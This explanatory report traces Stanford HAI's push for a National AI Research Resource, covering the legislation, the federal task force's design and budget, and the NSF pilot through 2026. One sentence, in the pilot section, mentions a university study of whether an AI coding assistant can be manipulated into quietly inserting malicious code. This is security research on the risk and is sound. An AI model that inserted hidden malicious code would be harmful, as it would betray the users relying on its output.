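# Stanford HAI's campaign for a National AI Research Resource

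## What did Stanford HAI ask for, and how did Congress take it up?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US federal program to give university researchers and students the computing power, data and technical help that AI research needs. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic science, has led a trial version since January 2024. More than one group proposed the idea. One of the earliest and most persistent was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a research and policy institute at Stanford University, which began promoting it in 2019 as a "National Research Cloud".

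John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed HAI together at the time, led the campaign. Etchemendy had earlier been Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer. Li is a professor of computer science. (By September 2026 the institute had a new director, James Landay.)

### Why academics ran short of compute

Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialized chips, needed to train and run AI models. Most modern AI relies on deep learning, in which software passes data through a network of simple mathematical units arranged in many layers. During training, the network processes thousands or even millions of examples until it can pick out the right patterns. Bigger networks and more examples require more arithmetic, and so more chips running for longer.

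*The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. It rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. It would have risen only about sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how many transistors fit on a chip. Cloud computing got cheaper over these years, but nowhere near fast enough to make up the difference.

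A university without large computers of its own can rent time on those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Prepaid time of this kind is called cloud credits. Before Congress acted, NSF was already subsidizing commercial cloud time through a project called CloudBank. The opening of a report in *Science*, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes one user, Vanessa Frias-Martinez, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who planned to study the journeys of thousands of Baltimore residents to find bottlenecks in public transit. HAI wanted a far larger program that would also provide data.

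### The call of March 2020

Etchemendy and Li made their case on 28 March 2020 in *National AI Research Resource* (2020), a short post on Stanford HAI's website. They wrote that AI, like the laser, gene sequencing, the internet and GPS, grew out of federally funded university research. They feared that universities were losing this role because academics could not get the compute or the large datasets that advanced AI required.

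Their example was Meena, a chatbot Google had announced earlier that year, which took nearly $1.5 million of compute to train. They wrote that academics and most corporations could not spend that much on a single research project, and that only a handful of companies could afford to work at this level. Data was also hard to get, since industry or government controlled most of the large collections.

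Meena was an expensive example. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body working on the same problem, put the compute for a leading-edge model at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). But costs soon rose, as Etchemendy and Li had feared. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, a column looking ahead to 2021, Li cited an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 may have consumed $5 million to $10 million of compute. That is three to seven times the figure for Meena. Li added that no US university had ready access to computation on that scale.

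HAI tended to treat two complaints as one: that universities had fallen behind companies, and that most universities had fallen behind a few rich ones. Etchemendy was making the second when he said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this research. Michael Sellitto, then HAI's deputy director, conceded in Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that elite universities could probably find the money to buy computers for ambitious projects, but he thought most other colleges increasingly could not.

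The March post contained two complaints that would cost very different amounts to address, and it gave no estimate for either. Funding experiments that cost tens of thousands of dollars each is an ordinary science program. Letting academics train the next GPT-3 is a much bigger undertaking, and its cost was rising every year.

Etchemendy and Li asked for a government-led task force that would also draw on academia and industry to establish the National Research Cloud.

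- **Compute.** The post asked for "affordable" access to high-end machines. Li, in *The Need for a National Research Cloud for Human-Centered AI Research*, a set of slides from 2020, was a little more specific: the discount should be substantial, and the hardware state of the art.
- **Government data.** Etchemendy and Li wanted researchers to have secure, privacy-protected access to records from Medicare (federal health insurance, mainly for older people), TRICARE (its counterpart for the military) and the Veterans Administration. With these, they argued, academics could look for ways to improve health and cut its cost. Weather data could help to forecast crop yields and dangerous storms.
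- **Expertise.** Researchers would also get help from people who knew how to put the machines and data to use.

HAI also wanted researchers to have access to government data, a request that press coverage usually neglected in favor of the price of chips. Sellitto argued that researchers go where the data is, which meant industry, even though much of what companies hold, such as Google's and Facebook's user data, has no great value to society. The government's health and weather records did have such value, but researchers found them very hard or impossible to obtain. Money alone does not solve that, because somebody has to work out how thousands of outsiders can analyze medical records without exposing the patients. Li's slides listed this among the questions for the task force, along with how to keep the research secure and which partners to work with. HAI did not yet offer its own answer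 in 2020.

Li's column did propose a budget of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years, though a range that wide is more a statement of ambition than a cost estimate. Even $1 billion a year would have roughly doubled the total federal request for non-defense AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, which NSCAI put at $973 million. According to VentureBeat, Li and Etchemendy had also urged the government in 2019 to raise its total investment in AI to $12 billion a year for a decade.

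### The letter that HAI held back

HAI dates the start of its campaign to late 2019. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Stanford HAI, 2021) describes Li and Etchemendy as "among the first" to issue the call, which is accurate because related ideas were already circulating. In February 2019, an executive order on AI had directed federal agencies to improve researchers' access to government data, models and computing. The next month, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) set out computer scientists' own agenda, which by VentureBeat's account included more data sharing and a national center of excellence.

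HAI's particular contribution was to organize the universities, persuading the presidents and provosts of 22 of them to sign on to a joint letter to the President and Congress. When the pandemic began, university leaders had campuses to look after, so HAI held the letter back, and Etchemendy and Li went ahead with their post alone.

According to several accounts, the letter was sent anyway. CSIS wrote that the universities had submitted it, Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud* treated it as a letter to the White House and Congress, and VentureBeat reported that the universities had sent it in 2019. HAI's account is more reliable, since the decision was its own. The 2019 date also looks wrong, because CSIS describes the letter as citing the cost of Meena, which Google didn't announce until 2020. Perhaps analysts and reporters obtained the text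 without HAI formally issuing it, which would explain how they could describe the contents of a letter that HAI said it was holding.

### The commission's draft and the bill

NSCAI was a more powerful ally than any university. It was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chairman. It advised the government on AI and national security, and had decided to send Congress recommendations every quarter rather than wait for its final report in 2021.

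The first batch, in March 2020, included a proposal very close to HAI's. The commissioners described a growing divide between "haves" in the private sector and "have nots" in academia, and proposed a National AI Research Resource. They wanted NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead a task force, which would have 180 days to write a roadmap covering who should own the resource, how to govern it, what it should be able to do and how to sustain it. A five-year pilot would follow. They asked Congress for $25 million for the pilot's first year, one-fortieth of the low end of Li's annual figure. Their staff had already drafted the legal text to create the task force and the pilot, and the commissioners included it in an appendix.

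On 4 June 2020 a bipartisan group introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act. Senators Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) led it in the Senate. The House sponsors were Democrats Anna Eshoo of California, whose district included Stanford, and Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, and Republican Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio. The House version, U.S. Congress' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020), kept the commission's task force but left out its pilot and $25 million.

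Many endorsements came at the end of the month. MeriTalk lists nine universities: Stanford, Ohio State, Princeton, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Penn State, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins. Yuan's *Top US AI Research Institutes and Tech Companies Support National AI Research* lists Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and the engineers' association IEEE. Schmidt and Work issued a joint statement in support.

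The sponsors promoted the cloud as a response to China at least as much as a resource for universities. Portman warned that China was "focused on toppling the United States' leadership in AI" and presented the cloud as a way to give talented Americans the tools to compete. Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative* pointed out that the platform would probably run on commercial cloud systems, so some of the companies that endorsed it could expect to sell to it.

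The Washington Times (2020) argued that a central hub for American research would give foreign spies a valuable new target, which the government would have to defend. The bill did direct the task force to assess security.

The bill did not pass on its own. LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists the House version as dead in committee, and ProPublica's page of the same title (2020) shows no Senate action beyond the first referral. But in the same week as the endorsements, according to Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research*, the House Armed Services Committee adopted the proposal as part of an amendment to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The provision became section 5106 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a broader AI package that Congress enacted as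 part of the defense act on 1 January 2021.

### What Congress ordered

In Section 5106, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the head of NSF to set up a task force to "investigate the feasibility and advisability" of a national resource and propose a roadmap for it. The task force was to have twelve technical experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations. Members from outside government would receive travel expenses but no pay. In the roadmap, the task force had to name an agency to run the resource, set goals and measures of success, explain how to pay for it, and assess security, privacy and civil rights. It also had to address the barriers that kept researchers from using government data.

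Congress made the final text more cautious than the June bill. It doubled the deadlines, to twelve months for an interim report and six more for a final one. It also added civil rights and disability groups to the list of bodies the task force had to consult, along with the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services.

Section 5106 set up only the task force. A federal program normally needs two laws, an authorization that sets it up and an appropriation that funds it, and Congress had passed neither for NAIRR. "There's no funding yet," Sellitto said two months later. Etchemendy and Li had asked for a task force to *establish* a research cloud, but Congress created one to study whether the country should have it. The White House announced the task force's formation that June, with Li among its members, in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial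 Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021).

### How much of this was HAI's doing?

HAI has been fairly restrained in claiming credit. Sellitto said that the institute "can take some credit for the idea", and according to the article that quotes him, it had a role in shaping the provision. Eshoo, the keynote speaker at an HAI event in 2023, went further and said she was "so indebted" to its leaders for their "early work and vision" (Stanford HAI, *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research*, 2023). Her praise is some evidence of HAI's influence because she was a lead sponsor, but she was speaking as HAI's guest.

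Senator Martin Heinrich had less reason to flatter HAI. His office's press release for a later bill, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, traces the recommendation for NAIRR to the National Security Commission on AI and says that HAI's work "significantly advanced the concept". The release cites the commission's final report, but that was not due until March 2021, after the 2020 act creating the task force had become law. The relevant document for that act is the commission's first set of recommendations.

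The wording of the law points to the commission even more clearly. NSCAI's staff defined the resource as a cloud-based system providing "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines with access to compute resources", along with AI-ready data, educational tools and user support. Congress dropped "cloud-based" and kept nearly everything else word for word. It also kept the commission's list of technical capabilities and its name for the resource. The commission's report cites HAI's March post under its original title, which began "National Research Cloud"; HAI's website now shows the same post under the commission's term. The route through Congress also came from the commission, whose staff had written the draft mainly with the defense authorization act in mind.

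NSCAI's report mentions HAI's call in a footnote, as "a similar proposal". HAI's post can't have been the source of NSCAI's idea, because it came out only in the last days of March, the month on the report's cover, and three days is too little time to draft a funding request and several pages of bill text. But the idea could still have come from HAI, which had been trying to win over university leaders since the previous year and may well have been talking to the commission too. Li's slides list NSCAI among the cloud's supporters. Separately, in November 2020, a White House committee published the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020).

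On this evidence, HAI probably did more than anyone to win universities' public support for the idea. Its terminology also lasted, and Portman was still saying "national research cloud" when he introduced a bill with the commission's name on it. The text and the legislative vehicle came from NSCAI. Some version of the task force might well have passed without Stanford, but passage in 2020 seems less likely without the commission.

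## What did HAI's blueprint and the federal task force propose?

In October 2021, while the federal task force was holding its early meetings, Stanford HAI published a detailed design for the National Research Cloud. Its lead writers were Daniel Ho, a law professor; Jennifer King, a privacy researcher; Russell Wald, HAI's policy director; and Christopher Wan, a law and business student. The blueprint grew out of a Stanford Law School class in which law, business and engineering students interviewed experts and worked through the options. Li gave a guest lecture, and Etchemendy reviewed the full draft.

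The Stanford team disclosed that the university had lobbied for the act that created the task force, and that Wald had done some of the lobbying. The team also wrote that HAI had published the universities' joint letter in March 2020, which contradicts the institute's other account.

### Who would get compute

The team wanted to start with principal investigators, the researchers (mostly faculty) whom a university certifies to lead projects. Federal agencies already require this certification for most grants. Investigators in any field that uses AI would qualify, and their students could work under them. The team thought opening the service directly to nearly 20 million college students would be unmanageable.

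Companies, including startups, would be ineligible. The country has more than 31 million small businesses, and the team expected many disputes over which of them employed "researchers". It also expected firms to set up subsidiaries in order to qualify, and thought that commercial AI was doing well without help.

Every eligible investigator would receive a base level of compute automatically, and anyone who needed more would go through a merit review. Reviewing every request would have been slow and expensive, as NSF already needs almost 240,000 reviews a year for its grants. Giving each university a block of compute to share out would have been easier but would have left the program with little control. Canada's national academic computing service, Compute Canada, already combined default access with a yearly competition. In 2021, 80 volunteers reviewed its roughly 650 applications in five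 months.

The team recommended a study of demand instead of saying how large the base level should be. This was a major gap in the plan, because the base level would largely determine the cost.

### Renting or building

The team recommended that the government both rent compute and own it. The program could start quickly by paying for time on commercial clouds, as NSF was already doing through CloudBank. Many researchers knew the cloud software, and a new supercomputer would take about two years to build, plus the time needed to choose a contractor. Meanwhile, the government would test a publicly owned system and use the results to decide on the long-term balance between renting and owning.

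The argument for owning the hardware was that it would cost less than renting. The team compared Summit, an IBM supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with equivalent hardware rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Summit has 27,648 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI. The team estimated Summit's cost from the government's 2014 request for bids, using a maximum of $155 million for construction, $15 million for one-off engineering and about $15 million for five years of maintenance. With interest, the total was about $192 million. The team then priced 3,456 AWS machines with eight GPUs each at the lowest public rates and subtracted a 10 percent discount that one major university had negotiated.

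If researchers ran the machines at full capacity around the clock for five years, AWS would cost about $1.4 billion, 7.5 times as much as Summit. The government would need an 88 percent discount to break even. In a second scenario, where researchers ran the machines at full capacity for only 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, AWS still cost around $540 million, or 2.8 times as much. The team justified this pattern by assuming that GPUs sit idle 30 percent of the time, but 42 busy hours in a 168-hour week leave them idle 75 percent of the time, so the scenario favored AWS more than the team's own assumption would have.

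However, $15 million for five years of maintenance probably leaves out most of the cost of electricity, housing and staff. Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million to run all its systems in 2021 alone. The team acknowledged that it might have missed some of these costs. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), includes a rule of thumb that running a system should cost no more than 20 percent of its purchase price each year. Applying that rate as a rough correction, Summit would cost about $340 million over five years. AWS would then be roughly four times as expensive under constant use, and 1.6 times as expensive with the daily peaks.

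Those ratios are closer to some of the universities' own experience. Purdue found AWS 2.7 times as expensive as its own cluster, and Indiana University's figures give a ratio of about 2.5, though Virginia Tech's give nearly nine. Owning looks cheaper for machines that stay busy, but the estimate of 7.5 times is probably too high. The finding was awkward for several of HAI's donors, since AWS, Google and Microsoft all supported the institute with money and cloud time. The team said donors were not involved in the work.

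### Data, privacy and ethics in the blueprint

Medical records had been the main example of useful government data in the 2020 call, but the blueprint left such sensitive records for last. Federal agencies keep their data apart partly by design, because the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how they can share personal records without consent. The blueprint therefore suggested starting with data that posed less risk to individuals, such as satellite images, weather data and labor statistics. Its best example was Landsat, a series of Earth observation satellites. Free access to Landsat images generates an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in economic benefits a year.

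Records from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the tax authorities would be available only once a system of tiered access was in place. Everyone would get data that was already public, and researchers would apply project by project for anything more sensitive. That data could not identify individuals, and researchers would analyze it in virtual "data safe rooms", which are secure cloud systems that monitor their users. To encourage agencies to take part, the team proposed letting those that contributed valuable new datasets use the compute.

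The team also advised against creating a new federal agency to run the service, because the Privacy Act's limits on sharing data between agencies could get in the way. It preferred to start with a federally funded research and development center, in which an outside organization does research for a government agency. Many national laboratories have this legal form. A public-private partnership would take over later, with agencies, academics and technology companies represented in its governance.

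Most users would face only light ethics checks. Researchers with base-level access would not be reviewed in advance, but could lose access after a serious violation. Those who wanted more compute or restricted data would have to submit an ethics impact statement. The team set a high bar for violations because it was wary of a government program deciding which academic research was acceptable.

### The task force and Li's part in it

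The task force had to produce its own design. Its first chairs were Lynne Parker of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF. NSF's Manish Parashar replaced Gianchandani in October 2021, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles, also of the White House office, replaced Parker in August 2022.

The Computing Community Consortium (2021) reproduced the original list of members, which had four from government, four from universities and four from private organizations, as Congress had ordered. Besides the two chairs, the government members were Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The university members were Li; Julia Lane of New York University; Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego; and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The private members were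 Daniela Braga of the data company DefinedCrowd; Mark Dean, who had retired from IBM and the University of Tennessee; Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI; and Andrew Moore of Google. Some members worked for potential suppliers. Moore ran Google Cloud's AI business, and Stanzione directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The task force held 11 public meetings online between July 2021 and January 2023 and consulted 65 experts. It received 84 responses to its first request for public comment and 24 to its second. The wider public showed less interest. A listening session in June 2022 was scheduled for two hours but ended after 55 minutes, with 48 people attending and eight speaking.

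Li's personal contribution is hard to establish. Stanford HAI's *HAI Co-Director Fei-Fei Li named to National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task* (2021) identifies her only as one of the 12 members. The White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021) names only the chairs. The NAIRR Task Force's *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2022), a slide deck from that February, lists Tabassi, Lane and Moore as the working group on security. The final report does not credit any recommendation to an individual member. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Li hoped that the task force would "bring all types of people and groups together", which reveals little about the design she favored. Minutes of the public meetings may show more.

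HAI answered both requests for comment, and Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, briefed the task force in April 2022 on how to review AI research responsibly.

### The federal design

The task force approved its final report on 13 January 2023 and published it on 24 January. Congress had asked whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and the task force concluded that it was both. Its four goals for the resource were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI.

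One agency would be NAIRR's "administrative home", funding and overseeing its core operations. Members were still discussing which agency to choose in October 2022, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). Most, but not all, chose NSF. Senior officials from NSF and other agencies would form a steering committee to set strategy. An independent "operating entity" outside the government would handle daily work such as building the website, writing the rules and processing applications.

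Universities, federal laboratories and companies would compete to supply computing, data, software and training, so the operating entity would not have to run all the computers itself. There would be at least 18 providers in the long run. The task force took the model from large physics facilities, where one agency looks after the core machine and partners fund the experimental stations around it. This arrangement would give many agencies a reason to support NAIRR, but Congress would have to fund it through several agencies' budgets.

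Researchers would log in once to a single portal, where they could search for datasets, choose a machine, submit jobs and check how much of their allocation remained.

The task force also specified NAIRR's computing capacity, which the Stanford team had left open. NAIRR would start with 48 million to 60 million hours on machines with four GPUs each, then triple that capacity. If the initial hours are annual, as the context suggests, they would keep 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running nonstop, about as many as Summit has.

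The starting amount would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each, or serve 25,000 of them and let up to 40 teams a year tackle a problem on the scale of GPT-3. Each of those teams would use as much compute as 625 ordinary users. Etchemendy and Li's original call had combined wide access with frontier research, but the two compete sharply for the same machines. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was also no longer at the frontier. By 2021, Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had built models with more than nine times as many parameters. The task force did want at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

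The task force proposed dividing data into two zones. NAIRR-Open would hold material suitable for classrooms and ordinary research, and NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected records. The secure zone would follow the "Five Safes", a set of checks on the project, the people, the computing environment, the data and whatever researchers take out. The members expected only open data to be ready at launch, so researchers would again have to wait for medical records.

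All users would take yearly training on privacy and civil rights. An ethics board would advise the operating entity, which would publish a register of projects and would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems.

The task force divided the work into four phases. In the first, lasting a year, the government would set up the steering committee and choose the operating entity. In the second, the operating entity would hire staff, write its policies and connect the first providers. The third phase, initial operation, would begin within nine months of the operating entity's appointment, or 21 months after the government launched the program. Full, steady operation would follow by the fourth year. The plan depended on Congress first authorizing and funding the program.

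The members also described a temporary pilot that would give researchers extra time on existing machines while the permanent system was being developed. NSF launched its own pilot a year later.

### What happened to HAI's advice

HAI had tried to influence the design before it was final. The NAIRR Task Force (2022) published an interim report in May, and Ho, King and colleagues (2022) responded to it in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that most of the report's recommendations already matched HAI's blueprint "very closely". They agreed with the task force's approach to choosing a management entity and with tiered access to government data, and asked for changes or additions on five other points.

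| HAI's advice in July 2022 | The final report in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Admit only researchers at US colleges and universities for the first three years | Not adopted. Nonprofits, government agencies and some small businesses with federal grants could also use NAIRR, with priority for academics |
| Rent commercial cloud time in the short run and build public machines for the long run | Mostly adopted, but with public and commercial machines together from the start |
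| Give everyone a base level of compute, and require applications only for more | Partly adopted. Everyone applies, but a request for about $1,000 of compute needs only a simple form and gets an answer within two weeks |
| Require ethics impact statements for larger requests | Not adopted as a rule. The operating entity and its ethics board would write their own criteria |
| Consider a process for complaints about unethical research | Adopted. The ethics board would handle complaints, and users could report concerns confidentially |

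The task force proposed to admit small businesses over HAI's objections, but only those with awards from particular federal programs. That restriction made HAI's case weaker than it looked. Ho and colleagues again pointed to the number of small businesses, but by HAI's own figures the two main programs make 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year, and an administrator could easily check a list of that size. HAI also worried that companies would take capacity from academics who needed it more. This concern was more reasonable, and the task force addressed it by giving academics priority.

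The points of agreement don't prove that HAI persuaded anyone. Mixing public machines with commercial clouds, for example, was already common in federal research. At the task force's first meeting, officials from the National Institutes of Health described how they connected their researchers with commercial providers.

### The $2.6 billion budget

The task force estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years. The yearly figures actually add up to $2.65 billion:

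| | First year | Each later year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The $2.25 billion would pay for three $750 million rounds of awards, one every two years. Each round would fund at least six providers for up to six years, so that about a third of the equipment could be replaced every two years. No award could exceed $200 million, with about $90 million for buying equipment and $110 million for running it. The operating entity's regular $60 million a year included $15 million for training and user support, $10 million for the portal and $5 million for integrating and curating data. Organizations that hosted data could also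 compete for the main awards.

To reach these totals, the task force started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. Demand had exceeded supply, and the task force calculated that meeting it would have cost more than $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people, far fewer than the 150,000 it hoped to serve at full capacity. Cheaper hardware and lighter use by students could explain part of the difference, but the budget looks tight for 150,000 users.

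The task force's plan was also much smaller than HAI's original idea. Its rounded total of $2.6 billion averages about $433 million a year, or $442 million without the rounding. That is less than half of $1 billion a year, the low end of the range given by Li, who sat on the task force. The plan also covered a shorter initial period.

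## What has been built, and who pays for it?

The task force had designed a program for Congress to authorize and fund, but Congress did neither in 2023. A bipartisan group introduced the CREATE AI Act that July to establish NAIRR permanently in law. The bill's text cites the task force's report as its basis. While the bill was pending, President Biden directed NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days as part of his October 2023 executive order on AI.

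An executive order can't appropriate money, so NSF had to begin with what it already had and what others would lend or give. It had a recent model in the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium, a public-private partnership it had helped to found, according to the *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* chapter of its budget request for 2025. NSF announced the pilot on 24 January 2024 in *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

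### Who contributes what

By 2026 NSF was working with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. These are some of the pledges that NSF lists:

| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to advanced models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU hours, with storage and staff time |
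| Vocareum | $2.4 million of classroom software and cloud resources, for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black and minority-serving colleges |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |
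| Department of Energy | Time on the Summit supercomputer and on experimental AI hardware |

Seven of the partners outside government put a dollar value on their pledges, which total about $57 million for the whole pilot phase. Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of it. The pledges probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since a cloud credit costs the seller less than its face value.

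Voltage Park's gift of about 1 million GPU hours, enough to keep about 114 GPUs busy for a year, is about half a percent of the roughly 200 million hours the task force wanted NAIRR to open with. However, ExecutiveGov describes the gift as time on Nvidia's high-end H100 chips, which do more work in an hour than the chips the task force had in mind.

Donors also decide what their gifts are for. Anthropic's offer helps a climate scientist but not a linguist, and OpenAI's larger sum is reserved for a few topics. Public machines are more flexible, and the pilot depends on them too. NSF expanded several of its supercomputing projects to serve the pilot.

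### From application to experiment

Researchers apply through a web portal that lists the available computers, cloud services, datasets and models. Successful applicants receive an allocation, such as time on a particular machine or credits on a particular cloud. Allocations don't cover salaries, so a professor still needs a grant to pay the students who do the work. NSF includes startups and small businesses among the pilot's intended users, although HAI had wanted to exclude companies for the first three years.

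Some projects are modest. Researchers at Cornell received a "startup allocation" for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models try to tie and untie knots. The models did well at simple untying and worse as the knots became more complex. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot's computers to test whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal, and found that this was a real risk.

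The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, is a more ambitious project meant to let researchers examine the inside of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Someone using a commercial chatbot sees only the words that come out. To study how the model produced them, a researcher has to read the numbers that pass between its layers, and often change some to see how the output changes. That requires a model whose developer has released its parameters, and enough GPUs to hold it. Few university laboratories have enough GPUs for the largest models.

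The Fabric is designed to host models on shared machines so that researchers elsewhere can run experiments on them remotely. It uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. This is a good use of a national program, because one large allocation can serve many laboratories that could not each justify their own. But in March 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still described what researchers would be able to do with the Fabric in the future tense, and it named no findings.

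### How many people has it reached?

NSF and its partners have published several counts, in different units:

- Over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states during the first 18 months (NSF, September 2025).
- Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with all 50 states represented (NSF, March 2026).
- Over 800 research projects, and "thousands of innovators and students" (NSF, September 2026).
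- About 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center).

The figures of 400 and 900 use the same unit, so the pilot roughly doubled its reach in a year. It is still much smaller than the task force's plan to serve at least 25,000 researchers and students at the start and 150,000 at full capacity. Vocareum alone had offered resources for 20,000 students, more than three times as many as the whole pilot had reached by March 2026.

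The pilot's presence in every state is weak evidence that it reaches the small colleges Etchemendy had in mind. One well-equipped flagship university can put a state in the count, and the totals don't separate flagships from other institutions.

NSF says the pilot has demonstrated demand for a national resource. Its September 2026 announcement did not include how many applications it received or rejected, or how the hours requested compared with the hours available. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether 800 projects represent most of the researchers who wanted help or a small fraction of them.

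There is also little evidence of results. NSF points to individual projects and says that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without the pilot. That may well be true, but NSF chose the examples, and nobody can know what those teams would have done otherwise. The task force had wanted to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation for this reason.

### Data and training

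The pilot has not delivered the Medicare, TRICARE and veterans' medical records that Etchemendy and Li asked for. The Department of Veterans Affairs pledged expertise, training and advice on trustworthy AI. The Department of Defense, which runs TRICARE, pledged expertise and a toolkit for responsible AI. The agency that runs Medicare isn't among the 13 federal partners.

Other agencies offered data that posed fewer problems. NASA and the US Geological Survey pledged datasets for developing AI models, the Department of Agriculture pledged its 2022 farm census, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration pledged data from a program that already publishes openly. HAI had originally wanted weather data, so it got part of what it wanted, but access to records that agencies couldn't simply post online was always the harder problem.

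The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead work on that problem under the name NAIRR Secure. NIH has promised access to some restricted biomedical data. Datavant, a health data company, pledged $2.6 million of tools and staff time for linking patients' records without revealing their identities. Two years after the launch, NSF still describes NAIRR Secure as "exploring" the use of privacy-preserving systems. The Stanford team and the task force had both expected sensitive records to come last.

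NSF has selected ten more datasets for the pilot and started a separate program to build national data systems, as ExecutiveGov's *NSF Expands National AI Infrastructure With New Data Systems, Research Datasets* reported.

Training has moved faster. Besides serving the 6,000 students, the pilot has offered workshops, and more than 600 people attended its annual meeting in Virginia in March 2026. NSF is setting up state and regional hubs, which will combine computing with teaching. Nvidia promised "boot camps" and hackathons, which presumably also teach people to use its products.

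### Surviving a change of president

The pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. NSF had the authority to support research computing without the order, and the new administration chose to keep the program. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the first budget request under Trump, includes plans to continue the pilot as "a proof of concept" for a full NAIRR.

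According to NSF, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" operations capability for NAIRR. NSF invited bids to provide it in September 2025.

NSF also changed how it described the program. Under Biden, it had promised to "democratize access" and engage "a broad and diverse population". By 2026, it was writing about American leadership and the global AI race. One of the task force's four goals had been to increase the diversity of talent; the corresponding goal is now to expand the AI workforce. The sponsors of the 2020 bill had presented the idea as a response to China from the beginning, so the new administration could reuse their argument. That probably helped the program survive, as did its low cost.

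### The operations center

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego center, will also direct the new one. Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, which hosts the San Diego center, and Dan Stanzione, who still heads the Texas center, were both members of the task force.

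The operations center will build a single national portal, support and train users, bring data and software together, and coordinate the organizations that supply the resources. It will also set up a forum for user feedback and gradually take over work from the teams that run the pilot. NSF will review its performance after 24 months and could renew the award for another five years.

This is close to the "operating entity" that the task force described, but the award averages $7 million a year, while the task force had budgeted at least $60 million a year.

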